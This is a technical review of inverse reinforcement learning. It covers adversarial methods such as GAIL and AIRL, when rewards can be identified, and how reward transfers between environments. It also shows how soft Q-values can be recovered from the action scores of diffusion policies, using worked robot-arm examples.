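# Inferring rewards from the score of demonstrated behaviour

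## Background: rewards, demonstrations and scores

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) searches for a reward function, a numerical measure of success, that would explain the recorded behaviour of a human or artificial expert. The dominant methods are adversarial. They train a classifier to distinguish the expert's behaviour from a learner's, and reward the learner for fooling the classifier. A newer family of methods starts from the score, which is the gradient of the logarithm of a probability density. A neural network can learn the score of the expert's actions by ordinary regression. If the expert picks actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their value, that score is also the gradient of the expert's value function, so it reveals part of the expert's aims without adversarial training. Judging whether values obtained this way deserve more trust than adversarial ones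 requires some definitions from reinforcement learning and diffusion models.

### States, actions and values

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). For example, a robot arm might have to reach for a cup on a table. At each time step, the state s consists of the arm's joint angles and the cup's position. The arm takes an action a, such as a small movement of the gripper, and the state changes to s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a, not on earlier history (the Markov property). A reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to each step, perhaps 1 when the gripper closes around the cup and −1 when it knocks the cup over. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state, or the probability density if actions are continuous.

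The agent aims for a high return, which is the sum of its rewards with later ones counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If a successful grasp twenty steps away earns a reward of 1, it contributes about 0.82 to the return with γ = 0.99, but only about 0.12 with γ = 0.9. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) gives another interpretation of γ, in which the agent has a 1 − γ chance at every step of permanently entering a state without reward.

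Two functions summarise what a policy can expect. V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a now and follows the policy afterwards. The Bellman equation ties them together:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)]

Reward and value differ even in the simplest cases, although they are easy to confuse. When the gripper is halfway to the cup, a move of one centimetre in the right direction may earn a reward of exactly zero, but its Q is high because the grasp lies ahead. A method that recovers Q has therefore not yet recovered r.

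### The inverse problem

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for a policy. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* reversed the problem by extracting the reward from optimal behaviour. The practical motive is that rewards are hard to write down. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) points out that even pushing a peg into a hole needs a non-trivial reward function if the robot sees only pixels. People find many such tasks easy to demonstrate.

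A less demanding way to use demonstrations is to copy them. Behaviour cloning treats each recorded state-action pair as a training example and fits a policy that predicts the action from the state. It needs no reward and no practice in the world. Its best-known weakness is compounding error, which Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusing States and Matching Scores*, attribute to every method that learns from a fixed set of demonstrations alone. A slightly wrong action moves the gripper off the paths the expert took, where the policy's predictions are worse, so the arm drifts further. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies*, also object that cloning copies actions without representing why they were desirable. If the robot is given a longer arm, the copied joint commands miss the cup, but the reward for closing the fingers round it still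 describes the task. In this sense, *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls a reward function a succinct form of an agent's preferences that another agent can take over.

Demonstrated behaviour is consistent with more than one reward. If r is the same constant everywhere and every episode lasts equally long, every policy earns the same return, so whatever the arm did was optimal. Less trivial rewards can also fit the demonstrations. Gleave and Toyer separate differences between rewards that can never change the best policy, such as multiplying all rewards by two, from those that do change it, but only in states the demonstrations never reached. If the expert never tipped the cup over, the recordings don't show what the arm should do with a spilt one, and more recordings of clean grasps won't show it either.

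### The maximum-entropy model of choice

Inferring a reward from behaviour requires a model of how the reward produced the behaviour. Perfect optimality is a poor model because an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2020), and under such a policy a single slip by a human demonstrator has probability zero. Most work on IRL instead assumes an agent that maximises its return plus a bonus of α times the entropy of its choice in each state. This entropy grows as the probabilities spread more evenly over the actions. Gleave and Toyer point out that a suboptimal action can then be explained as a random mistake, so no set of demonstrations is impossible under the model. They also stress that the entropy must count only the agent's own choices, because if it also counted the randomness of the world, the agent would earn a bonus for risky actions.

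Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, set out the solution for continuous actions:

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / α)

V(s) = α · log ∫ exp(Q(s, a′) / α) da′

Q and V are now the soft Q-function and the soft value, which include entropy bonuses as well as rewards. Soft Q is the current reward plus all later rewards and bonuses, while soft V also includes the bonus for the agent's current choice. The Bellman equation keeps its earlier form. The expression for V, called a log-sum-exp, is the value that makes the probabilities add up to one. Q − V is the soft advantage of an action, which equals α · log π(a|s) by the first formula. An expert who chooses actions with these probabilities is soft-optimal.

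The constant α is the temperature. Let the gripper pass an obstacle either on the left, with Q = 2, or on the right, with Q = 1. With only two actions the integral becomes a sum, and the formulas give:

| Temperature α | Probability of left | Probability of right | Soft value V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 2.31 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 8.44 |

As α shrinks towards zero, V approaches the larger of the two Q-values and the agent becomes an ordinary maximiser. At α = 10, the agent chooses between the two actions almost uniformly at random, and most of V is entropy bonus. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration* (2024) notes that the soft policy stays random for any α above zero. The policy depends only on the ratio Q/α, so doubling both the rewards and the temperature leaves the expert's behaviour unchanged, and behaviour alone cannot determine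 the scale of the reward.

The model rules out a constant reward unless the arm moves at random, because an agent that can gain only entropy spreads its choices evenly. However, the model also assumes that mistakes become exponentially rarer the more reward they lose, and that a slip at one moment doesn't make the same slip likelier when the arm next reaches the same state.

### The score, and how to learn it

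For a density p(x), the score is ∇ log p(x). It is a vector that points in the direction in which the density rises fastest in proportion to its size. Here x will usually be an action, though it can equally be a state or a whole trajectory. For a one-dimensional Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation s, the logarithm of the density is −(x − μ)²/(2s²) plus a constant, and differentiation gives

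score(x) = −(x − μ) / s²

Suppose that in one state the expert moves the gripper sideways by 3 cm on average, with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The score is 0 at 3 cm, +1 at 2 cm and −2 at 5 cm, which is a fairly strong pull back towards the mean. For a more consistent expert, with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm, the score at 5 cm would be −8.

We work with scores because they do not depend on the density's normalising constant. We can write any positive density as exp(−E(x))/Z, where E is an energy, low where the density is high, and Z is the integral that makes the total probability one. Z is usually too hard to compute in many dimensions, but it does not depend on x, so it disappears when we differentiate the log-density, and the score is −∇E(x). *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that we can still recover the density from the score. Integrating the score along a line from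 a reference point gives the log-density up to a constant, which we can find because the total probability must be one.

A regression on the score needs target values, and a file of recorded actions contains none. An early remedy, by Hyvärinen in 2005, rewrites the squared error so that the unknown score drops out, but the new expression contains derivatives whose cost can grow with the square of the number of dimensions. Denoising score matching, which Vincent proposed in 2011, avoids them by adding noise. Take a recorded action x, draw ε from a standard Gaussian, and form y = x + σε, where σ sets the noise level. Then train a network S to minimise the average of

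‖S(y) + ε/σ‖²

The target −ε/σ is available because the experimenter drew ε. It is the score, at y, of the little Gaussian centred on x.

It may seem odd that this should work, since the network sees only y and can never tell which noise produced it. The reason lies in what least squares does with an unpredictable target. The best prediction in that sense is the conditional expectation, as Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, puts it in a preliminary note, and so the ideal network outputs the average of −ε/σ over all the ways in which y could have arisen. Now consider the density q(y) of the noised data, which is a blend of little Gaussians, one centred on each possible x:

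q(y) = ∫ p(x) · N(y; x, σ²) dx

Differentiating under the integral multiplies each Gaussian by its own score, −ε/σ. Dividing by q(y) turns the weights of the blend into the probabilities that y came from each x. The result is

∇ log q(y) = E[−ε/σ | y]

which is the very average that the ideal network outputs. An equivalent statement, Tweedie's formula, says that the best guess at the clean action is y + σ² ∇ log q(y): one step from the noisy action along the score.

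The network thus learns the score of the noised data, which differs from the expert's own score, and the difference matters when inferring preferences. In the gripper example, noise with σ = 1 turns a Gaussian of variance 1 into one of variance 2. At 5 cm the learned score is then −1, while the expert's is −2. From the learned score, Tweedie's formula gives an estimated clean action of 4 cm, halfway back to the mean. With σ = 0.1, the learned score at 5 cm is −1.98, a negligible difference from the expert's.

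When the noise is very small, noised samples stay close to the recorded actions, and the network gets almost no training in the gaps between them. Heavy noise fills the gaps but blurs the detail. In 2019, Song and Ermon therefore used a range of noise levels and trained one network that takes the level as a further input. The target ε/σ is very large when σ is small, so Ji and colleagues weight each squared error by σ², as is common, to make every level count about equally. The weighted task amounts to predicting ε, and dividing the predicted noise by −σ gives the score.

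A diffusion model combines such a network with a procedure for generating samples. The procedure starts from pure noise and moves the sample along the learned score at each noise level, from highest to lowest. The early steps determine the coarse structure, and the later steps add detail.

### Diffusion policies

*Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to robot control. Its network receives the robot's observation (camera images, for instance), a noisy action sequence and the noise level, and predicts the noise. To act, the robot draws a random action sequence, removes the predicted noise step by step, carries out the first part of the resulting sequence and then plans again. In the real-world experiments, the network was trained with 100 denoising steps but used only 10 to generate actions, which took a tenth of a second on a single graphics card.

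The diffusion policy's advantage over simpler forms of cloning is clearest when the expert has more than one good option. If half the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a policy that predicts the average action drives into the obstacle. In a task of pushing a T-shaped block, the diffusion policy learned to go round the block either way and kept to one way in each run. Chi and colleagues report an average improvement of 46.9% over earlier methods across 15 simulated and real tasks.

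A diffusion policy is still behaviour cloning and returns no reward. For each state, it contains an estimate of ∇ₐ log π(a|s), the score of the expert's actions, blurred by the added noise. Chi and colleagues derive the result for an expert who follows a fixed linear rule, a = −Ks, where K is a matrix. The ideal noise prediction is then (a + Ks)/σ, where σ is the noise level. This prediction leads the robot to the right action, but its slope with respect to a depends only on σ, because the expert always takes the same action in a given state.

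### Regression beside a classifier

Chi and colleagues also compared their policy with one that learns the energy E directly. Score regression doesn't need Z, but learning E requires estimating it from a sample of wrong actions, and errors in that estimate are a known source of instability. In their runs, the energy-based policy's prediction error spiked during training and its success rate swung from one checkpoint to the next, so choosing a final version meant testing many checkpoints.

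Wu and colleagues made a similar argument against adversarial IRL. Its learner and classifier are trained against each other, like the two halves of a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces fakes and a discriminator tries to detect them. Such networks are prone to unstable training and to mode collapse, where the generator produces only a few kinds of sample. Diffusion models, which are trained by plain regression, had meanwhile produced better images and sound. Adversarial IRL also takes more computing time. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the loop in which each new reward requires more training of the policy and each new policy requires a new reward. A score network fitted to the expert's data has a fixed target, because the recordings stay the same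 and the loss differs from the true squared error only by a constant.

These reasons to expect smoother training come largely from work on image generation and behavioural cloning, which did not aim to recover a reward. Their relevance to IRL depends on the maximum-entropy model, in which the score of a soft-optimal expert's actions, multiplied by the temperature, equals the gradient of the soft Q-function with respect to the action.

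## Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning and the rewards it returns

Early IRL algorithms were slow because they ran a complete round of reinforcement learning each time they adjusted the reward. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, argued that anyone who only wants a copy of the expert's behaviour can skip learning the reward. They proved that IRL followed by reinforcement learning amounts to matching the expert's visitation density, which measures how often a policy visits each state and action, with later visits counting for less. With no restriction on the reward, the match is exact. But exact matching is impractical in a large environment, because a finite set of recordings contains no visits to most state-action pairs. Their algorithm, GAIL, therefore uses a classifier to measure the mismatch.

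### GAIL: a reward that fades

Let D(s, a) be the classifier's estimate of the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert rather than the learner. (Ho and Ermon label the two classes the other way round, but the method is the same.) GAIL first runs the learner's current policy and records the pairs it visits. The classifier then takes a gradient step to better separate these pairs from the expert's. Finally, the policy takes a small step to increase its return under the surrogate reward −log(1 − D), and the cycle repeats. Because the estimated gradient is noisy, the policy step uses trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far the policy can move at once.

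For given visitation densities ρ_E of the expert and ρ_π of the learner, the best possible classifier is

D(s, a) = ρ_E(s, a) / (ρ_E(s, a) + ρ_π(s, a))

If the expert closes the gripper around the cup three times as often as the learner does, D is 0.75 for that state-action pair and the surrogate reward is 1.39. For a pair that the learner visits three times as often as the expert, D is 0.25 and the reward is 0.29. These differences in reward push the learner towards the expert's behaviour, and they shrink as the learner gets closer to it. Once the two densities are equal, D is 0.5 and the reward is 0.69 for every pair.

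A new agent trained on this constant reward would learn nothing about cups. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore call GAIL's classifier unsuitable as a reward. GAIL is useful for the policy it produces. In simulated control tasks, with demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs each, that policy almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance on the harder problems. On a humanoid body it matched the expert at every dataset size, while behaviour cloning never exceeded 60%. However, GAIL needed about as much time in the simulator as reinforcement learning needs with the true reward.

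### AIRL: a classifier with a reward inside

Fu, Luo and Levine kept the contest but changed the form of the classifier. In the simplest version of their algorithm, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), it is

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s))

Here π is the learner's policy, whose density the program can compute, so training the classifier changes only the function f. The learner's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s, a) − log π(a|s). The second term, averaged over the learner's actions, is the entropy bonus from the maximum-entropy model. The learner therefore solves a maximum-entropy problem with reward f and temperature 1.

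At the ideal end point, D is one half everywhere, as in GAIL, so the classifier no longer distinguishes the expert's behaviour from the learner's. But here this requires exp(f) to equal the expert's policy. So f = log π_E(a|s), which is the soft advantage at temperature 1, and f still encodes the expert's preferences.

Setting AIRL's formula equal to the best possible classifier also shows what f contains before the learner has caught up:

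f(s, a) = log π_E(a|s) + log(d_E(s) / d_π(s))

where d_E and d_π measure how often expert and learner visit the state. The second term is a distortion that favours states the learner neglects. It does not depend on the action, however, so the gradient of f with respect to the action is ∇ₐ log π_E(a|s), the score of the expert's actions. A perfect AIRL classifier and a perfect score network thus agree about how the expert ranks actions within a state. If score-based values deserve more trust on that point, the reason must be that regression on fixed data estimates the quantity better than a classifier trained against a changing learner.

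### When the reward can be recovered

The soft advantage is a poor reward to use in other environments, because it favours whatever the expert would have done in the original one. Fu and colleagues illustrate this with three states. From S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B, and from either the agent must return to S. The agent earns +1 for each visit to A and −1 for each visit to B. A second reward, which pays +1 for action a and −1 for action b regardless of state, produces the same behaviour. If the actions' effects are swapped, so that a leads to B and b leads to A, an agent trained on the first reward switches to b and still reaches A, but one trained on the second keeps choosing a and ends up in B every time.

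The second reward is a shaped version of the first. Potential-based shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for some function Φ of the state. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this leaves the best policy unchanged, since the added terms cancel along a trajectory except at its start. To separate shaping from reward, the full version of AIRL splits f into two learned parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

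The hope is that h absorbs the shaping and leaves the reward in g. Fu and colleagues prove that an optimal f gives g = r + constant and h = V + constant under the following conditions:

- The true reward depends only on the state, and so does g.
- The environment is deterministic, so an action in a given state always has the same result.
- All states are linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such pairs connects them.

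In a deterministic environment the soft advantage is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), which already has the form of f. So g = r and h = V is one solution, and the linking condition excludes others. If some other g and h gave the same f, then for every possible move

g(s) − r(s) − [h(s) − V(s)] = −γ[h(s′) − V(s′)]

The left side doesn't involve s′, so h − V must have the same value at every possible successor of s. The links extend this equality to all states, so h − V is constant, which makes g − r constant too.

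The condition can fail in ordinary-looking cases, including the three places above. A and B are linked because S can lead to either, but no place can lead to both S and one of the others, so S is linked to neither. Adding a bonus of 1 for being in S and a penalty of γ for being in A or B leaves the agent's behaviour exactly the same, because each penalty cancels the discounted bonus for the return to S. An agent given this reward in a new environment where it could wait in S would stay there to collect the bonus. If the expert had been able to wait in each place, its behaviour would have ruled out the bonus.

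The requirement that the reward depend only on the state is the hardest condition to meet in practice, since many tasks penalise effort, which depends on the action. This restriction also made imitation worse in one of Fu and colleagues' tests. On a simulated running cheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 when its reward could depend on the action, slightly above the expert's 1,811, but only 892 with a state-only reward.

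### The transfer tests of 2017

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL with a known reward, in small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where only state 0 gave a reward. AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant when g depended only on the state, but returned a shaped reward when the learned reward could depend on the action.

Two larger experiments tested whether a reward learned in one environment could train a new policy in another. In the first, a point moved through a small maze to a goal. A wall forced it round the left side during the demonstrations and round the right side in the test. In the second, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards. The test version had two shrunken, disabled front legs, so it needed a different gait. The comparison included GAN-GCL, an earlier adversarial method that classifies whole trajectories, and a GAIL policy carried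 over without retraining. The scores are means over five runs, and higher is better.

| Method | Altered maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL, state-action reward | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAIL policy, carried over | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

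In the maze, the state-only reward was almost as good as the true one, whereas the state-action version of AIRL rewarded the old path, which the wall now blocked. With the state-only reward, the ant learned a new gait, crawling on its two hind legs, while the other methods failed to move it forwards at all. Its score of 130 was still well under half of the score achieved with the true reward. The tests showed that adversarial IRL could return a portable reward in tasks with continuous movement, though in these tests it did so only with the state-only restriction. Both tasks were simulated and had goals that suit a state-only reward.

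### Later attempts to explain the failures

Several groups later reported poor transfer from AIRL. In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) traced much of this to the algorithm that trains the policy while the reward is being learned. Many of the poor results came from versions that used soft actor-critic (SAC), an efficient method that reuses old experience and includes an entropy bonus. The researchers compared SAC with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns only from fresh experience, in five transfers, three between mazes and two from the normal ant to a disabled or long-legged one. Rewards learned with PPO and then used to train a new policy with SAC came close to the true reward in all five. Rewards learned with SAC transferred badly, even though SAC had made AIRL better at imitation.

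It is less clear why SAC should degrade the reward. Zhang, Liu and colleagues attribute this to its entropy bonus, which in their proof leaves a term in the recovered reward that depends on the expert's policy. But their proof assumes that the learner has an entropy bonus and the expert does not. When both have one, as in Fu and colleagues' derivation, the extra term disappears. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024), a follow-up with some of the same authors, instead attributes the problem to the variance that comes from learning on old experience. Swapping one whole algorithm for another cannot separate these explanations.

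Both papers also propose a new condition for recovering the reward, but it doesn't hold up. They rightly object that linked states are not enough when transitions are random. Suppose there are three states, where the middle one leads to any of the three with equal probability and the agent can never leave the outer two. All three are linked, but if chance alone decides the moves, the agent has no influence and its behaviour reveals nothing about the reward. The papers instead require P minus the identity matrix to have a rank one less than the number of states, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's policy.

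The three places S, A and B satisfy that requirement, because the agent can get from each place to every other, but the bonus for S still can't be detected. The proof mistakenly solves for the unknown shaping function as if the two rewards were already equal. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou then show that a large random transition matrix almost always has the required rank, and conclude that AIRL's failures come from training and not from its design. This does not follow if the rank condition is insufficient. Their random matrices also let nearly every state lead directly to every other, whereas a gripper that moves a centimetre at a time can reach only nearby positions in one step. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, had already given necessary and sufficient conditions for recovering state-only rewards, as part of a general theory of which rewards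 produce the same behaviour.

### Recent evidence on transfer

*Does Latent Context Help?* (2026) tested several IRL methods outside robotics, on Arctic ship routes, and then froze each learned reward to train new agents. A new agent trained on an AIRL reward reached unfamiliar destinations in 59% of episodes, against 9% for random movement. But when complete routes were generated directly from the learned models, AIRL's were at least twelve times too long. An older method based on maximum causal entropy produced routes that were 0.77 times the correct length and much closer to the real ones.

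The shipping results also varied with details of the implementation. A standard version of AIRL with a state-only reward had the best transfer score, 0.81 ± 0.06. Another implementation predicted the ships' moves better, but its transfer score was 0.35 ± 0.24, with large differences between training runs. The paper concludes that reliable transfer depended more on the form of the reward and the stability of training than on the extra context variables it was meant to test. Its results also suggest that a reward shouldn't be judged by how well the accompanying model predicts the expert.

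More varied demonstrations can reveal some of what a single environment hides about the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) chose which environments the expert should demonstrate in, from a set of 100 random mazes that shared one reward. Its method did as well with 20 demonstrations as a method that took the mazes in turn did with 100. It often picked mazes whose goals were unreachable. In an open maze of this kind, a soft-optimal expert wanders at random, which shows that all the reachable places have the same reward. This approach requires an expert who is available to give new demonstrations, so it can't be applied to a fixed set of existing recordings.

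### Instability, and methods that avoid the contest

Part of AIRL's instability comes from a shortcut in how it raises the likelihood of the demonstrations. The exact gradient increases the reward of what the expert did and decreases the reward of what the best policy for the current reward would do. Older algorithms solved for that best policy, but AIRL uses the learner's current policy instead. Fu and colleagues prove that the two gradients match if the learner is already optimal for f, but during training it usually isn't, so the reward adjusts to the mistakes of a half-trained policy. *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Diwan, Tateo and colleagues, 2026) says that this approach gives up stability and guaranteed steady improvement for speed.

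The classifier can overfit and separate expert from learner by irrelevant details, so Zhang, Liu and colleagues ran several policy updates for each classifier update. The reward log D − log(1 − D) also grows without limit as D approaches 1, rising from 0 at D = 0.5 to 6.9 at D = 0.999. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher*, still use this reward, with a classifier built from a relative of diffusion models. They warn that it can extrapolate poorly when the learner strays far from the demonstrations, and they add a second training signal that pulls the learner's actions back towards the expert's.

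Some methods avoid adversarial training without using a score. IQ-Learn (2021) trains a single soft Q-function, which determines the policy and, through the Bellman equation, the reward. Maximum-likelihood IRL adjusts the reward directly to make the expert's behaviour more probable. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2025) shows that the standard non-adversarial methods all do this, explicitly or implicitly, and proposes a version with a theoretical guarantee that the likelihood never falls.

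In *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Diwan and colleagues also return a reward without a classifier. They search for a better policy only near the previous one, then shrink the change in the reward until the new policy is optimal for the updated reward. They report an aggregate score 2.4 times that of the best earlier imitation methods. In *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025) train a policy so that the features it can expect to encounter in future match the expert's. Their method can learn from a single demonstration without recorded actions, but it learns no explicit reward, so it can serve as a comparison only for imitation.

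A score-based method differs from AIRL in at least two ways, because it uses a score and drops adversarial training. To show that the score improves IRL, the method would have to beat both AIRL and a non-adversarial method that doesn't use a score. Because of the results with PPO and SAC, tests of transfer should also pair the AIRL baseline with a policy algorithm with which AIRL is known to recover rewards that transfer.

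## Mathematical results: what a known score says about value

A score network gives the slope of the soft advantage, which AIRL's reward equals at its ideal end point. The proof of this is short, but recovering a value from the slope is harder and can fail even when the imitation is good.

### The identity

A soft-optimal expert chooses actions with density exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/α). Taking logarithms gives

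log π(a|s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / α

Now differentiate with respect to the action. V depends only on the state, so it drops out, and multiplying by α leaves

∇ₐ Q(s, a) = α · ∇ₐ log π(a|s)

Ji et al. and Chen et al. both built reward-learning algorithms on this identity in 2026. The identity applies only to continuous actions, because a discrete choice, such as one between two buttons, has no gradient.

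Suppose that in one state the gripper can move sideways by *a* centimetres, with Q = −2(*a* − 1)² and α = 0.5. The best movement is 1 cm. Dividing Q by α gives −4(*a* − 1)², and the exponential of that is a Gaussian centred on 1 with variance 1/8. Its score is −8(*a* − 1). Multiplying the score by 0.5 gives −4(*a* − 1), which is the derivative of Q. At *a* = 1.5, the score is −4 and Q is falling at a rate of 2 per centimetre.

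Behaviour alone doesn't fix the scale of Q, so an observer has to get the temperature from somewhere else. The noise added in training also flattens the inferred slope. With σ = 0.1 cm the slope becomes −3.7(a − 1), which is close enough to the true slope for most purposes. With σ = 0.5 cm it would be −1.3(a − 1), and the expert would appear to care only a third as much about precision as they really do.

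A less obvious assumption concerns what the expert would do without any preferences. The usual entropy bonus implies that such an expert would choose uniformly at random. Chen and colleagues allow for another reference policy μ, from which the expert departs only at a cost, and the identity becomes

∇ₐ Q(s, a) = α · (∇ₐ log π(a|s) − ∇ₐ log μ(a|s))

Suppose the expert's habit is a Gaussian centred on 0 with variance 1/4, whose score is −4a. The slope of Q is then −2(a − 2), so Q peaks at 2 cm, although the expert's most frequent movement is still 1 cm. Recordings from this one state fit both explanations equally well.

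### The same relation in reverse

Psenka, Escontrela and colleagues (2024) had already used the relation in the opposite direction in *Learning a Diffusion Model Policy from Rewards via Q-Score Matching*. Their agent learns Q from rewards, then trains the score network of a diffusion policy by regression on ∇ₐQ times a constant that corresponds to 1/α. Each update differentiates through a single evaluation of the network, whereas some other methods differentiate through the whole denoising procedure. In simulated control tasks, the resulting policies matched, and sometimes beat, SAC and another standard algorithm.

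The theorem behind Q-score matching is weaker than the identity. Psenka and colleagues prove, for the ordinary Q-function with no entropy bonus, that the score of an optimal policy points in the same direction as ∇ₐQ, with a positive factor that may vary between states and actions. If that factor is unknown, the score does not determine Q, because a gentle slope with a large factor gives the same score as a steep slope with a small one. In the maximum-entropy model, the entropy bonus fixes the factor at 1/α everywhere. Inferring values from a score therefore depends much more on that model than training a policy does.

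### Adding up the slope

The difference in Q between two actions is the sum of the slope along a path from one to the other:

Q(s, a) − Q(s, a₀) = α ∫ ∇ₐ log π(a′|s) · da′

where the integral runs from a reference action a₀ to a. In the gripper example, integrating −4(a′ − 1) from 1 to a gives −2(a − 1)², the original function. Any constant added to Q in that state would have vanished on differentiation, so the method recovers Q only up to an offset that can differ from state to state.

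Integrating the score compares nearby actions well but works poorly across a gap in the demonstrations. Consider an expert who passes an obstacle either 3 cm to the left or 3 cm to the right, with a standard deviation of 1 cm on each side. If the expert uses both routes equally often, the routes have the same Q. If the expert goes left nine times out of ten, the left route is better by α · log 9, or about 2.2α. The scores in these two cases are almost identical near either route. About 99% of the 2.2α comes from within 1 cm of the middle, where only about 2% of the actions fall. The ranking of the routes therefore depends on the network's accuracy where it had the least data. Heavier training noise helps to fill the gap, but counting how often the expert goes each way would estimate the difference more directly.

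### Circular preferences

A sideways movement has only one dimension, so there is essentially one path between two actions. Most robot actions have several dimensions, so different paths between two actions need to give the same answer. They do if the field is conservative, meaning it is the gradient of some scalar function. The true score is conservative because it is the gradient of the log-density, but a network that outputs a separate number for each dimension of the action may not give a conservative field.

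Let x be the gripper's forward movement and y its leftward movement, both measured from the expert's favourite action. If both have a standard deviation of 1 cm and are independent, the true score is (−x, −y). Suppose that the network has learned a slightly rotated version:

(−x − 0.1y, −y + 0.1x)

Four movements lie 1 cm forward, left, back and right of the favourite, and the expert values them equally. But integrating the learned field along a straight line from forward to left makes left better than forward by 0.1α. By the same calculation, back is better than left, right is better than back, and forward is better than right, each by 0.1α. A direct comparison of forward with back gives a tie. No reward function can reproduce such cycles. Ji and colleagues point out that they violate transitivity, a basic requirement of rational choice.

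The fault shows in the field's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each input. A gradient field has a symmetric Jacobian, but here the forward component changes by −0.1 per centimetre of leftward movement and the leftward component by +0.1 per centimetre of forward movement. *Composition and Control with Distilled Energy Diffusion Models and Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) describes how to measure the asymmetry without computing the whole matrix, by multiplying random vectors by the Jacobian and by its transpose and comparing the results.

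Watching the policy act would not expose this error. The added rotation moves probability around circles of constant density, so as much flows into every region as out of it. With small enough denoising steps, the faulty network would generate exactly the right distribution of actions. *Diffusion Models Observe Only Gradients* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) proves the general result. It splits the score error into a gradient part, which can distort the distribution of samples, and a part that leaves that distribution unchanged. The second part contains all of the circularity and can be arbitrarily large without affecting the samples.

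Khelifa and colleagues also estimated both parts of the error in trained image models. The gradient part fell by two to three orders of magnitude during training, and the invisible part came to make up most of the remaining error. In their smallest network, the gradient part had a rank correlation of 0.97 with a standard measure of image quality, compared with 0.76 for the total error. So a diffusion policy's success rate is weak evidence that its score can be integrated.

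Measurements in physics suggest that the asymmetry is usually small. In *Generative diffusion models for lattice field theory*, Aarts, Habibi and colleagues (2026) report a small but non-zero curl, or local rotation, in a two-dimensional score, and line integrals that depend on the path. *Diffusion Models for Sampling Near Criticality in Lattice Field Theories* (2026) reports a trained score whose asymmetry was orders of magnitude smaller than a random field's, but well above that of an exactly conservative field. These networks modelled physical systems, so a robot policy trained on a few hundred demonstrations may behave differently. Even a small rotation matters when the actions being compared are nearly equal in value or far apart. In the example, the errors are nine times as large at 3 cm from the favourite movement.

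### Two remedies

One remedy is to make the network output a single number, the energy E(s, a), and differentiate it to get the score. Ji and colleagues train such a network with the usual denoising loss. The resulting preferences are transitive by construction, and no path integral is needed because Q equals −αE plus an unknown offset that depends only on the state.

This design takes more computation to train. Aarts and colleagues explain that the loss contains the network's own gradient, so training has to differentiate twice, and the network needs smooth activation functions. Researchers disagree about whether the restriction affects sample quality. *Give Me a Brake!* (2026) cites an early comparison by Salimans and Ho, in which energy networks did as well as unrestricted ones of similar architecture. It also points out that the restriction does not exclude the optimum, since the target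 at every noise level is itself a gradient. *On gauge freedom, conservativity and intrinsic dimensionality estimation in diffusion models* (2024) describes the findings as contradictory. The dispute matters less for inferring rewards, because a reward has to be a scalar.

The other remedy keeps an ordinary score network and afterwards fits the nearest gradient field to it. In *Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models*, Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2023) prove that exactly one gradient field is nearest in squared distance. They approximate it by training a second, scalar network so that its gradient matches the output of the frozen diffusion models. In the example above, an ideal fit discards the rotation and returns (−x, −y). This approach has the advantage of working with diffusion models that are already trained.

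The proof by Nuti and colleagues weights errors equally over all of space and assumes that their total is finite. That assumption excludes even the Gaussian scores used here, which grow without limit. The training loss used by Nuti and colleagues avoids the problem by weighting errors by the density of the noised data, as Khelifa and colleagues do in their theory. This weighting also makes the fit most reliable near the demonstrations.

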